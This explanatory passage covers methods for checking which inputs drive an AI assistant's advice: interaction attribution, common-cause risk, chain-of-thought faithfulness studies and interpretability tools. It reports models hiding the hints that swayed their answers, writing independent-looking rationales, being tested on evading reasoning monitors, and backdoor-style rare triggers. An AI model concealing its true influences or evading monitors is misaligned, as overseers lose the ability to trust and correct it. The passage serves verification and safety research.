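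### Writing out every interaction

The pairwise test extends to groups of any size. The *Möbius transform* gives each set of inputs S a term:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

For a pair, this is the four-run test with nothing else in the file. The bridge has three non-zero terms: 1 for C, 1 for A and B together, and −1 for all three. These are the coefficients of the earlier formula ab + c − abc. The output for any partial file is the sum of the terms whose records are all present. For the complete file, that sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

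If C turned out to be false, the AB term would be the only remaining support for the advice. Someone might miss this and dismiss the AB and ABC terms as irrelevant because they cancel out on the complete file.

A different list of terms can describe the same model exactly. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of term in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. An AND term, which they treat as synergy, applies when all of its inputs are present. An OR term, which they treat as redundancy, applies when at least one is present. With OR terms alone, the bridge rule is 1 for A or C, plus 1 for B or C, minus 1 for A or B or C. Like the AND terms, this reproduces the advice on all eight partial files, but it pairs A and B each with C instead of with each other.

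Programs that use both kinds therefore require a choice of how to divide the output between them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to search for the division that gives the sparsest list of terms. A short list is easier to check, but the model doesn't determine that it is the right one.

Möbius terms for many inputs are also sensitive to noise. The term for ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error of typical size e, the term's error is about 32e, since 32 is the square root of 1,024. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* also warns that a little noise in the output can distort the terms, especially those with many inputs.

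The *Fourier transform* of the same outputs is less sensitive to noise because each of its terms is an average:

F(S) = average over all partial files of v × (−1)^(number of inputs in S that are present)

On the bridge, the constant Fourier term is 5/8. The terms for A and B are −1/8 each, and the term for C is −3/8. The terms for AB and ABC are +1/8 each, and those for AC and BC are −1/8 each. Multiplying the three single terms by −2 gives the linear surrogate's weights, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Multiplying the pair terms by 4 gives the averages of the results in the table, +1/2 for AB and −1/2 each for AC and BC. Software can also convert a complete set of Fourier terms exactly into Möbius terms.

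### Searching among a thousand inputs

A file of 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Testing every pair with the rest of the file intact would take 500,501 runs: one with the complete file, 1,000 with one sentence removed and 499,500 with two removed. These runs would still miss any coupling that appears only when some third sentence is absent.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing the groups one by one. Their method assumes that the Fourier transform is *sparse*, meaning that only a few of its terms are large. It also assumes *low degree*, meaning that the large terms involve few inputs. It then works as follows:

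1. The program takes eight random patterns of inputs and combines them in every possible way to make 256 masks. It runs the model on each mask and computes the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. Each of the resulting 256 numbers is the sum of a great many of the original terms, but if large terms are rare, most of these sums contain at most one.
2. To identify the large term in a sum, the program repeats the 256 masks with a chosen group of inputs flipped, so that kept inputs are dropped and dropped inputs are kept. A term changes sign if the flipped group includes an odd number of its inputs. Repeating this with other groups gives each term a characteristic pattern of signs.
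3. The program chooses the groups according to a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Such a code lets a receiver recover a message even if some of its bits arrive wrong. Here the message is the list of inputs in the large term, and the errors come from all the small terms in the same sum.
4. Once the program has decoded a term, it estimates the size and subtracts it from the other sums that contain it. This can expose another term, so the program tries the decoding again.
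5. The recovered terms form a surrogate, which the program can convert into interaction scores.

Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of 256 masks. For 1,000 inputs, the code requires 55 flipped versions of each set as well as the original, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. At their settings, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the inputs in the term and the wrong signs total no more than five. A more tolerant decoding step can sometimes succeed above this limit.

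The tests of the method used film reviews, questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP). The models were small, with DistilBERT used for the reviews and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for the questions. Each surrogate was scored by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that it predicts on new random masks.

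| Task and length | SPEX | Best surrogate without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Including interactions improved the predictions throughout, so they clearly matter in these tasks. But on long inputs the improvement was often small, and between a quarter and a half of the variation remained unexplained, which is a lot of behaviour for a verifier's list to omit.

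HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences that answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three labelled sentences. This is encouraging, but the labels mark what a person would need to answer the question. A model might get the right answer from something else, and a perfect method's results would then differ from the labels.

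Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming *hierarchy*, which means that if a group of inputs has a large Fourier term, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They checked this on film reviews and image captions by taking the groups with the largest terms and dropping one input at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest. The check used only terms found by SPEX, so it could not count any that SPEX missed.

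ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits the data on one input at a time, which suits hierarchical effects because part of the effect is visible after the first split. ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees and keeps the largest, about 200 in the examples Butler and colleagues examined.

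With about a tenth of the runs, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX. It also predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a LASSO surrogate without interactions. The saving makes a real difference for long inputs. For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. In one comparison, which works out to about 5,300 runs for 100 inputs, SPEX failed to beat LASSO at picking out influential inputs on three of the four datasets, while ProxySPEX beat it on all four. (Butler and colleagues also applied the method to training images and to a model's internal components.)

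Hierarchy fails for the staircase light with two switches, which has a large Fourier term for the pair and none for either switch. Splitting the data on one switch therefore doesn't help a tree predict the light. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse when the important terms are few but not hierarchical. A verifier would face the same problem with a model that relies on two readings only when they agree.

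### The altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you" haven't stretched. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

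According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the model's wrong answer. SPEX instead found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Together, these words resemble the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was responding to that familiar question instead of the one it was asked.

Butler, Kang and colleagues later tested the two explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026). They report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect on the answer, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate almost to zero. This is better evidence than the scores because it tests a prediction on new text. It doesn't establish that all four words are necessary. Showing that would require testing other combinations, such as replacing "pulling" and "lever" while leaving "trolley"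 in place.

The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did about as badly, answering 11.8% correctly, but Kang and colleagues found that different parts of the text misled it. Removing the last sentence, about stretching, raised its score to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. A verifier who had tested Llama as a stand-in for GPT-4o mini would have seen the same mistake but listed the wrong words as misleading.

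### Interactions that change with the formatting

If a list of interactions describes how a model reached its answer, the list shouldn't change much when someone types "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each format, they computed the interactions among words in the question and the options. They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign reversed or its size changed by more than a factor of two.

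In their examples, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Across the full set, when the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% were stable. Interactions among few words were the most stable, and those among many words were the least stable. Larger models and instruction-trained models had more stable interactions, but most of the improvement was in interactions among few words.

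Qin and colleagues read this as hidden instability in how the models reason, but some of it may come from the arithmetic. A Möbius-type term for many words combines a large number of outputs, so it can magnify small changes in them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* explains that the method they follow has a step for removing small noise, but nobody knows how much of the instability remains after that step. Either way, a verifier shouldn't rely on a large interaction found with only one layout of the file. Repeating the analysis after a trivial change of layout would show whether the interaction persists.

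Lou and colleagues looked for another kind of stability by comparing different models on the same prompt. They typically found 50 to 150 important interactions per prompt. Pairs of models often shared some of these, and the shared ones tended to involve fewer words. The interactions found in only one model tended to cancel each other out, and Lou and colleagues suggest that they behave like noise. That may be reasonable for predicting the next word of an unchanged prompt, but effects that cancel on the complete file may stop cancelling when one record is removed, as the AB and ABC terms on the bridge show.

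### A rare combination that the fit does not show

A surrogate can have a nearly perfect R² and still miss something important. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two effects: one input adds 1 whenever it is present, and ten other inputs together add 1 only when all ten are present. If the tester keeps each input with probability one half, all ten remain in only 1 of every 1,024 (2¹⁰) masks on average.

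Across the masks, the ordinary input's effect has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The variance of the ten-input effect is 1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024, or about 0.00098. A surrogate that includes only the ordinary input therefore has

R² = 1 − 0.00098 / (0.25 + 0.00098) ≈ 0.996

But on the complete file, the one case the verifier is asking about, the output is 2 and the surrogate predicts about 1.

More runs help less than one might expect. With 1,000 random masks, there is a 38% chance that none contains all ten inputs. About 42 of the 43,008 masks that SPEX uses for 1,000 inputs would contain all ten, but the Fourier transform splits the effect into 1,024 terms of size 1/1,024, each of which looks like noise. The same effect is sparse under the Möbius transform, which represents it as a single term of size 1.

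Leave-one-out failed on the bridge, but it works well here because removing any one of the ten inputs lowers the output by 1. It fails again if a second group of ten inputs can produce the same effect, because removing an input from one group leaves the other intact. Half-masking doesn't help in that case either, because only about 1 mask in 512 leaves at least one group complete.

The tester can also vary the removal rate. If each input is kept with a probability of 0.9, all ten remain in about 35% of the masks, but both members of a redundant pair are missing from only 1%, compared with 25% under half-masking. A sensible approach is to use several removal rates and compare the surrogate's prediction for the complete file with the model's real output. A large gap means the surrogate is missing some combination of inputs, although it doesn't show which one.

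This weakness matters for safety because dangerous behaviour may depend on a rare trigger. Someone planting hidden behaviour in a model would choose a combination that rarely occurs by accident, and an average over random masks gives such a combination almost no weight. If the trigger isn't in the file, removing parts of the file can't reveal it.

### Records that can be wrong together

Even a complete list of interactions would leave out shared sources, which no test of the model can reveal. Their effect on the risk can be large. Suppose each bridge record is wrong with probability 0.1. Under the original rule, the advice loses its support if C is wrong and at least one of A and B is also wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability is

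0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.019

If A and C always fail together, perhaps because the inspector based the report on the strain gauge, the probability rises to 0.1. Each record is as reliable as before, but the advice is about five times as likely to lose its support. For cases in between, with B still independent, the probability is

0.01 + 0.9 × (probability that A and C are both wrong)

so the verifier mainly needs to estimate how often A and C would be wrong at the same time.

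A shared source can reduce risk. If A and B fail together and C is independent, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A and B are both needed for their half of the rule, so it is better for their errors to coincide than to occur separately. A shared source is dangerous when the records that share it back each other up. Tests for coupling help to find such records, because a negative interaction, like the one between A and C, suggests that two records are backups for each other. The verifier should investigate the origins of those records first.

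To investigate them, the verifier needs *provenance* records, which state where a piece of data came from: the instrument, the person who took the reading, the date, and any earlier documents the author used. The verifier traces each record back through its sources and looks for a source that two records share. In the bridge example, report C might trace back to the inspector's notes, and from there to the same gauge that produced reading A.

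Safety engineers deal with the same problem in power stations and aircraft, where they call it *common-cause failure*. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators, which were supposed to back each other up. In a common-cause analysis, engineers identify what the supposedly redundant components share, such as a manufacturer, a power supply, a room, a maintenance crew or a piece of software. They then add each shared factor to their model as a separate possible failure with its own probability. Where the risk is too high, they remove the shared factor or add a backup that works in a different way.

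A verifier can do much the same with an AI system's inputs. Once the provenance records show that A and C depend on the same gauge, the verifier can test the gauge's influence by removing both. Doing so changes the advice from "reopen" to "keep closed", so the gauge is a critical input even though neither A nor C is critical alone. The verifier can then have someone check the gauge, or ask for an inspection by a person who hasn't seen its readings.

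Provenance records also have gaps. An author may not mention a document that influenced a report, and text copied from one website to another often loses any reference to the original. Shared origins are harder to detect when one of the sources is the model's own knowledge. If an assistant relies on both an attached manual and a figure it learned in training, the two may look like separate support when both come from the same edition of the manual. A verifier without access to the training data can't trace where the learned figure came from, and should be cautious about counting it as separate support.

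## Reading the model's written reasoning

Tests for coupling can take thousands of runs, but a verifier can read a chain of thought without running the model again. If the bridge assistant writes "The inspection report is clear, so the bridge can reopen", the report is an obvious candidate for the list of critical inputs. The text may also include a fatigue rate learned in training, and removing documents from the file would never reveal that input.

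Before relying on the written reasoning, the verifier needs to know whether the inputs it mentions affected the answer, whether it omits any that did, and whether the written steps themselves produced the answer. Reasoning that passes one of these checks can fail another. For example, the steps may produce the answer without mentioning a document that influenced them. Or the text may list every important input correctly and have no effect on the answer.

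### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence about omissions comes from a simple experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint was a critical input, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They know one input that should be on the list, which someone checking a real file would not.

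According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They found that cues such as a suggested answer swayed models whose explanations never mentioned the cue. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that in that study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so long reasoning isn't necessarily complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

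Young ran the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, the rate at which models mentioned the hint in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

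How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 53.9% for a user's suggested answer and 35.5% for the kind mentioned least. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is a problem for a verifier because most of the records behind sensible advice are helpful ones.

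All these percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a text "mentions" a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggested answers, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference between a rate of 40% for one model and 50% for another, from two different studies, may therefore be due entirely to the classification methods.

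A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a verifier who sees only the final answer gets a much worse list of what influenced the model.

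### Omission and incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling every such omission unfaithful, because any readable account of a model's computation must leave things out. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then asked whether the models would mention the hint if given more chances.

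For each question, they generated 128 chains of thought and kept the n that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that a random k of them include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, reached almost 0.9 on average. The other two stayed below 0.5. For two subtler hints, the answer hidden in XML metadata and a pattern of black squares beside the correct options, extra samples made little difference.

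Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than false. But the score rises with k whenever a sample has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each sample had a 13% chance, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. So a model that omits the hint 87% of the time could still score near 0.9. They reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the curves for metadata and black squares would also be flat if the chance of mentioning those hints were close to zero.

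Their distinction matters more for judging whether a model's explanations are dishonest than for verification, because a critical input missing from the list goes unchecked whatever the reason. A verifier can miss fewer inputs by generating the reasoning several times and pooling the inputs it mentions. With Gemma, a pooled list from 16 samples would nearly always have included the professor but would usually still have lacked the metadata.

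A verifier can look for gaps without planting anything. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) gave the written steps to a second model, GPT-4o mini, without the original question, and checked whether it could recover the answer. Among questions the first model had answered correctly, the second model succeeded on 98.1% of school-level maths problems but only 38.5% of HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, where the steps relied on facts that the text didn't contain. If the second model fails, a verifier has reason to look for a missing data point. Success shows only that the steps are enough to reach the answer, since the first model may have reached it some other way.

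### Whether the steps lead to the answer

Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and letting the model finish. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. The models' answers depended on the text much more on some tasks than on others.

In the bridge example, a tester could change "the load limit is 30 tonnes" to "40 tonnes" in the assistant's reasoning. If the advice changes, the statement is a critical input. If the advice stays the same, the assistant may have ignored its own reasoning, it may have checked the file again and corrected the figure, or either limit may have been acceptable. The tester can't tell from the unchanged advice which explanation is correct.

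Zaman and Srivastava took only cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. With two larger models, the highest rate was 72%. The written reasoning was therefore helping to produce the answer even though it left out a critical input.

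They measured this more exactly with *causal mediation analysis*, which splits a hint's effect into the part that goes through the reasoning and the part that doesn't. The tester has the model write its reasoning once with the hint and once without it, then pairs each version of the reasoning with each version of the prompt. The figures below are invented and give the probability of the hinted answer.

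| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Changing only the prompt gives the direct effect, 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. Changing only the reasoning gives the indirect effect, 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. These add up to 0.65, but the total change is 0.75. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction between the hint and the reasoning, the same quantity that the four-run test measures for two records.

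With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, but smaller for the black squares. But when the larger Qwen-3-32B saw the metadata hint, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

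The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots test on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusion.

The indirect effect is more worrying for a verifier. They could check every step of such a text, find each one true and never learn that a professor's opinion may have affected which true facts the model wrote down.

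### Resampling from one sentence

Replacing the whole text doesn't show which steps matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this for single sentences as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times, recording each final answer.
2. Do the same with the sentence left in place.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning as the one removed.
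4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

importance = Σ p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with it.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose the model writes a sentence proposing to check the result by converting the number to decimal, and including that sentence lowers the share of continuations that end in 20 from 80% to 30%, with the rest ending in 19. The sentence's importance is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53 using natural logarithms.

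Earlier researchers had used a simpler method: they interrupted the model after each sentence, forced it to answer at once and looked for the sentences after which the answer changed. The sentence about converting to decimal would score close to zero under this method, because the model has not yet done the conversion, and the calculation that follows would score higher. When Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods on the same reasoning, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

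Resampling can make a step look irrelevant when the answer depends on it. Suppose the bridge assistant writes "The calibration record is valid", and a tester removes the sentence. The assistant still has the file, so it repeats the statement a few sentences later and gives the same advice. The sentence scores near zero, even though a false calibration record might have changed the advice. The repetition hides the dependence just as a backup record does in leave-one-out, except that this backup doesn't exist until after the tester removes the original. Discarding continuations that begin with a similar sentence doesn't help if the statement reappears later.

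A tester can detect this by checking how often the removed statement reappears. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much the probability of a later sentence changes when an earlier one is missing, which suits this purpose. The tester can also cut the statement again each time it returns. If the statement was copied from the file, changing the record itself is simpler, because the assistant then can't restate the old version.

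The experiment was small, using one model of 14 billion parameters and 20 chains of thought about ten maths problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. The average chain had 144 sentences, so resampling all of it would take about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried switching off the model's attention to one sentence at a time. The effects on later sentences agreed with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly (average correlation 0.20). It is also unclear whether recalled facts would score as low in a task that depends on a file of records as they did in maths.

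### When a model has to write its reasoning down

There is more reason to read the chain of thought on hard tasks than on easy ones. A model that can answer directly doesn't need to write anything down first. But when a task takes more steps than the model can do without writing, it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest flagship model, provides evidence of this. OpenAI measured *monitorability*, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first model did from the text it produced. In one kind of test, the testers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judged whether the change had influenced the answer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally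 did better still when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

The same report shows that, at most lengths, a monitor could infer less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but not on two others. One of those two used health questions to which the testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale".

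This last result should concern a verifier most, because a full, plausible argument gives no sign that an input is missing. A verifier can see when reasoning is short or empty and decide not to rely on it. Oddly, Astra's final answers on the same health questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's keyword count, acknowledgments were more common in the reasoning than in the final answer, so it makes sense to read both.

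OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the system card, says the findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the evasion results, but the decline on the health questions appeared without that instruction.

The tests that did use instructions show that Astra's written reasoning can be only loosely connected to its answers. When OpenAI asked it to follow rules about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol complied in 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly.

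Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. A verifier could also switch off an assistant's reasoning, and if the assistant still gave the same advice, it didn't need the text to reach that advice. However, OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting for Astra. Even professional evaluators have limited access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't read Sol's chain of thought.

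### Models that respond identically to a test

Hints, edits and resampling all change something and record the response. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove a limit on any detector of unfaithful reasoning that works only in this way. Let R(M) be the complete record of how model M responds to a chosen family of interventions, and let the detector's score be some function g of that record. Then

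if R(M₁) = R(M₂), then g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂))

The proof follows almost directly from the definition, since a function gives the same output for the same input. Suppose one bridge assistant works out its advice in the steps it writes, while another computes the advice directly from the records and then writes steps to match. A tester who only removes records could get the same text and advice from both every time, so no analysis of those results would reveal which assistant was which.

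A different intervention might distinguish the two assistants. If the tester leaves the file alone but edits the reasoning to read "the inspection report lists cracks", the first assistant may change its advice, while the second will not. Evidence from inside the model might also distinguish them. The theorem applies to one family of interventions at a time, and it doesn't show that training ever produces two models that match this exactly. But however many tests are added, two models could still match on all of them.

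How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to check. Both assistants respond to the same records, so the list of critical inputs in the file is the same for both. They differ in whether the written steps affect their advice. If the written reasoning contains a wrong fatigue rate recalled from memory, the mistake can affect the first assistant's advice but not the second's.

Verdicts on whether a model's reasoning is faithful can also vary randomly between runs. Mohammad and colleagues ran several types of detector on 14,996 chains of thought from eight models, and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. More than 80% of the disagreement came from random differences between runs rather than from the changes. Averaging four runs of an existing detector did almost as well as the new detector they had built for the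 purpose. A verifier therefore shouldn't put much weight on a single verdict that a piece of reasoning is faithful.

### Using the text to choose what to test

The text is most useful for suggesting which records to ablate. In the bridge example, suppose the assistant writes only that the inspection report, C, is clear. The verifier removes C and runs the model again. The advice is still to reopen, but the new reasoning cites the strain reading, A, and the calibration record, B. The verifier removes A as well, and the advice changes to "keep closed". Restoring A and removing B has the same result. In three extra runs, the verifier has found a backup that leave-one-out missed, by using each new chain of thought to choose which records to remove next.

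The first chain of thought in this example may have been faithful. If the assistant relied on C, a faithful account did not need to mention A and B, which mattered only once C was gone. So even a model that always reported what it used would not give the verifier a complete list of critical inputs.

The procedure also fails if the reasoning never mentions an important record, as with the patient's opinion. The verifier can partly address this with one more run that removes every unmentioned document at once. If the advice changes, the reasoning left out something that mattered, and the verifier can find it by restoring half of the removed documents at a time. If the advice stays the same, the unmentioned documents may still be backups for the mentioned ones. The verifier can check for this by removing the mentioned documents instead and seeing whether the advice stays the same.

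## Looking inside the model

Removing records from the bridge file can show that the assistant's advice depends on the strain reading (A) and the calibration record (B) together, but it can't explain why. If the assistant has learned that a reading from an uncalibrated gauge is worthless, this dependence should hold for other gauges and bridges. If it has instead learned to rely on a reading when the word "valid" appears a few lines below, the dependence could vanish in a file with a different layout. Someone who could see how the model combines the two records would know which to expect without testing every new file.

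Researchers look inside a model by studying its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Each token has its own long list of activations, which the layers update one after another. Attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within each list.

### Probes, autoencoders and patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. A researcher could run the assistant on several hundred files, half with valid calibration records and half with expired ones, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on new files, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of activations that predict whether a model will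 refuse a request. An earlier layer might cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects, so changing the pattern might not affect the refusal.

A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for recurring patterns, called *features*, without any labels:

z = ReLU(Eᵀx + b)

x ≈ Dz + c

Here x is the list of activations, z lists how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training finds values of E, D, b and c that rebuild x accurately while keeping all but a few entries of z at zero. Researchers then give each feature a name, such as "Texas", based on the kind of text that activates it.

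The second equation only adds features together, which is a drawback for studying coupling. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sum of "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish Starbucks from a text that mentions a star and some coffee. A standard autoencoder can learn a separate Starbucks feature, but that feature doesn't show which simpler features it combines. PolySAE adds terms for products of two or three features. The learned strength of these terms was almost unrelated to how often the features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the terms don't just measure co-occurrence.

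A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can run a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs.

*Activation patching* copies some activations from one run into another to test whether they affect the output. Suppose a tester removes the inspection report (C), so that the advice to reopen needs both A and B. The tester runs the assistant once with a valid calibration record and once with an expired one, then repeats the valid run with the activations at one place replaced by those from the expired run. If the advice changes to "keep closed", information about the calibration record passes through that place and affects the advice.

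### From Dallas to Austin

Patching tests one place at a time. An *attribution graph* maps a whole route, from one word of the output back through features to the input tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs and put it in their place. This gives a replacement model whose features people can try to name.
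2. They run a prompt, hold attention fixed at the pattern it had in the original model, and add *error nodes* that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs.
3. They draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects. The size of the arrow is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They delete the features and arrows that contribute little to the output word.

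The arrows into a feature add up, and the feature becomes active only if the total passes a threshold.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Simplified, the graph has two routes:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

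capital → say a capital → say Austin

The two input words meet in the "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut alongside these steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku completed the sentence with other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. A prompt about Oakland produced a graph of the same shape, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku's output was "Sacramento".

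A verifier would want this kind of explanation for A and B. It gives a reason for the coupling and correctly predicts what happens with another state. It may not extend much further, since features for places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

When two arrows lead into one feature, the inputs can be coupled by synergy, where the feature needs both, or by redundancy, where either is enough, and the arrows look the same in both cases. Suppose "Texas" and "say a capital" each contribute 0.6 to "say Austin". The coupling is synergy if the feature's threshold is 1 and redundancy if it is 0.5.

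Suppression may not settle the question either, because Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to negative values instead of zero. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives two contributions of 0.6, either one is enough to switch it on. But changing one of them to −0.6 brings the total to zero and switches the feature off. The Oakland prompt is better evidence. It contains "capital" but not "Dallas", and Haiku doesn't answer "Austin", so "capital" alone is not enough.

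Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

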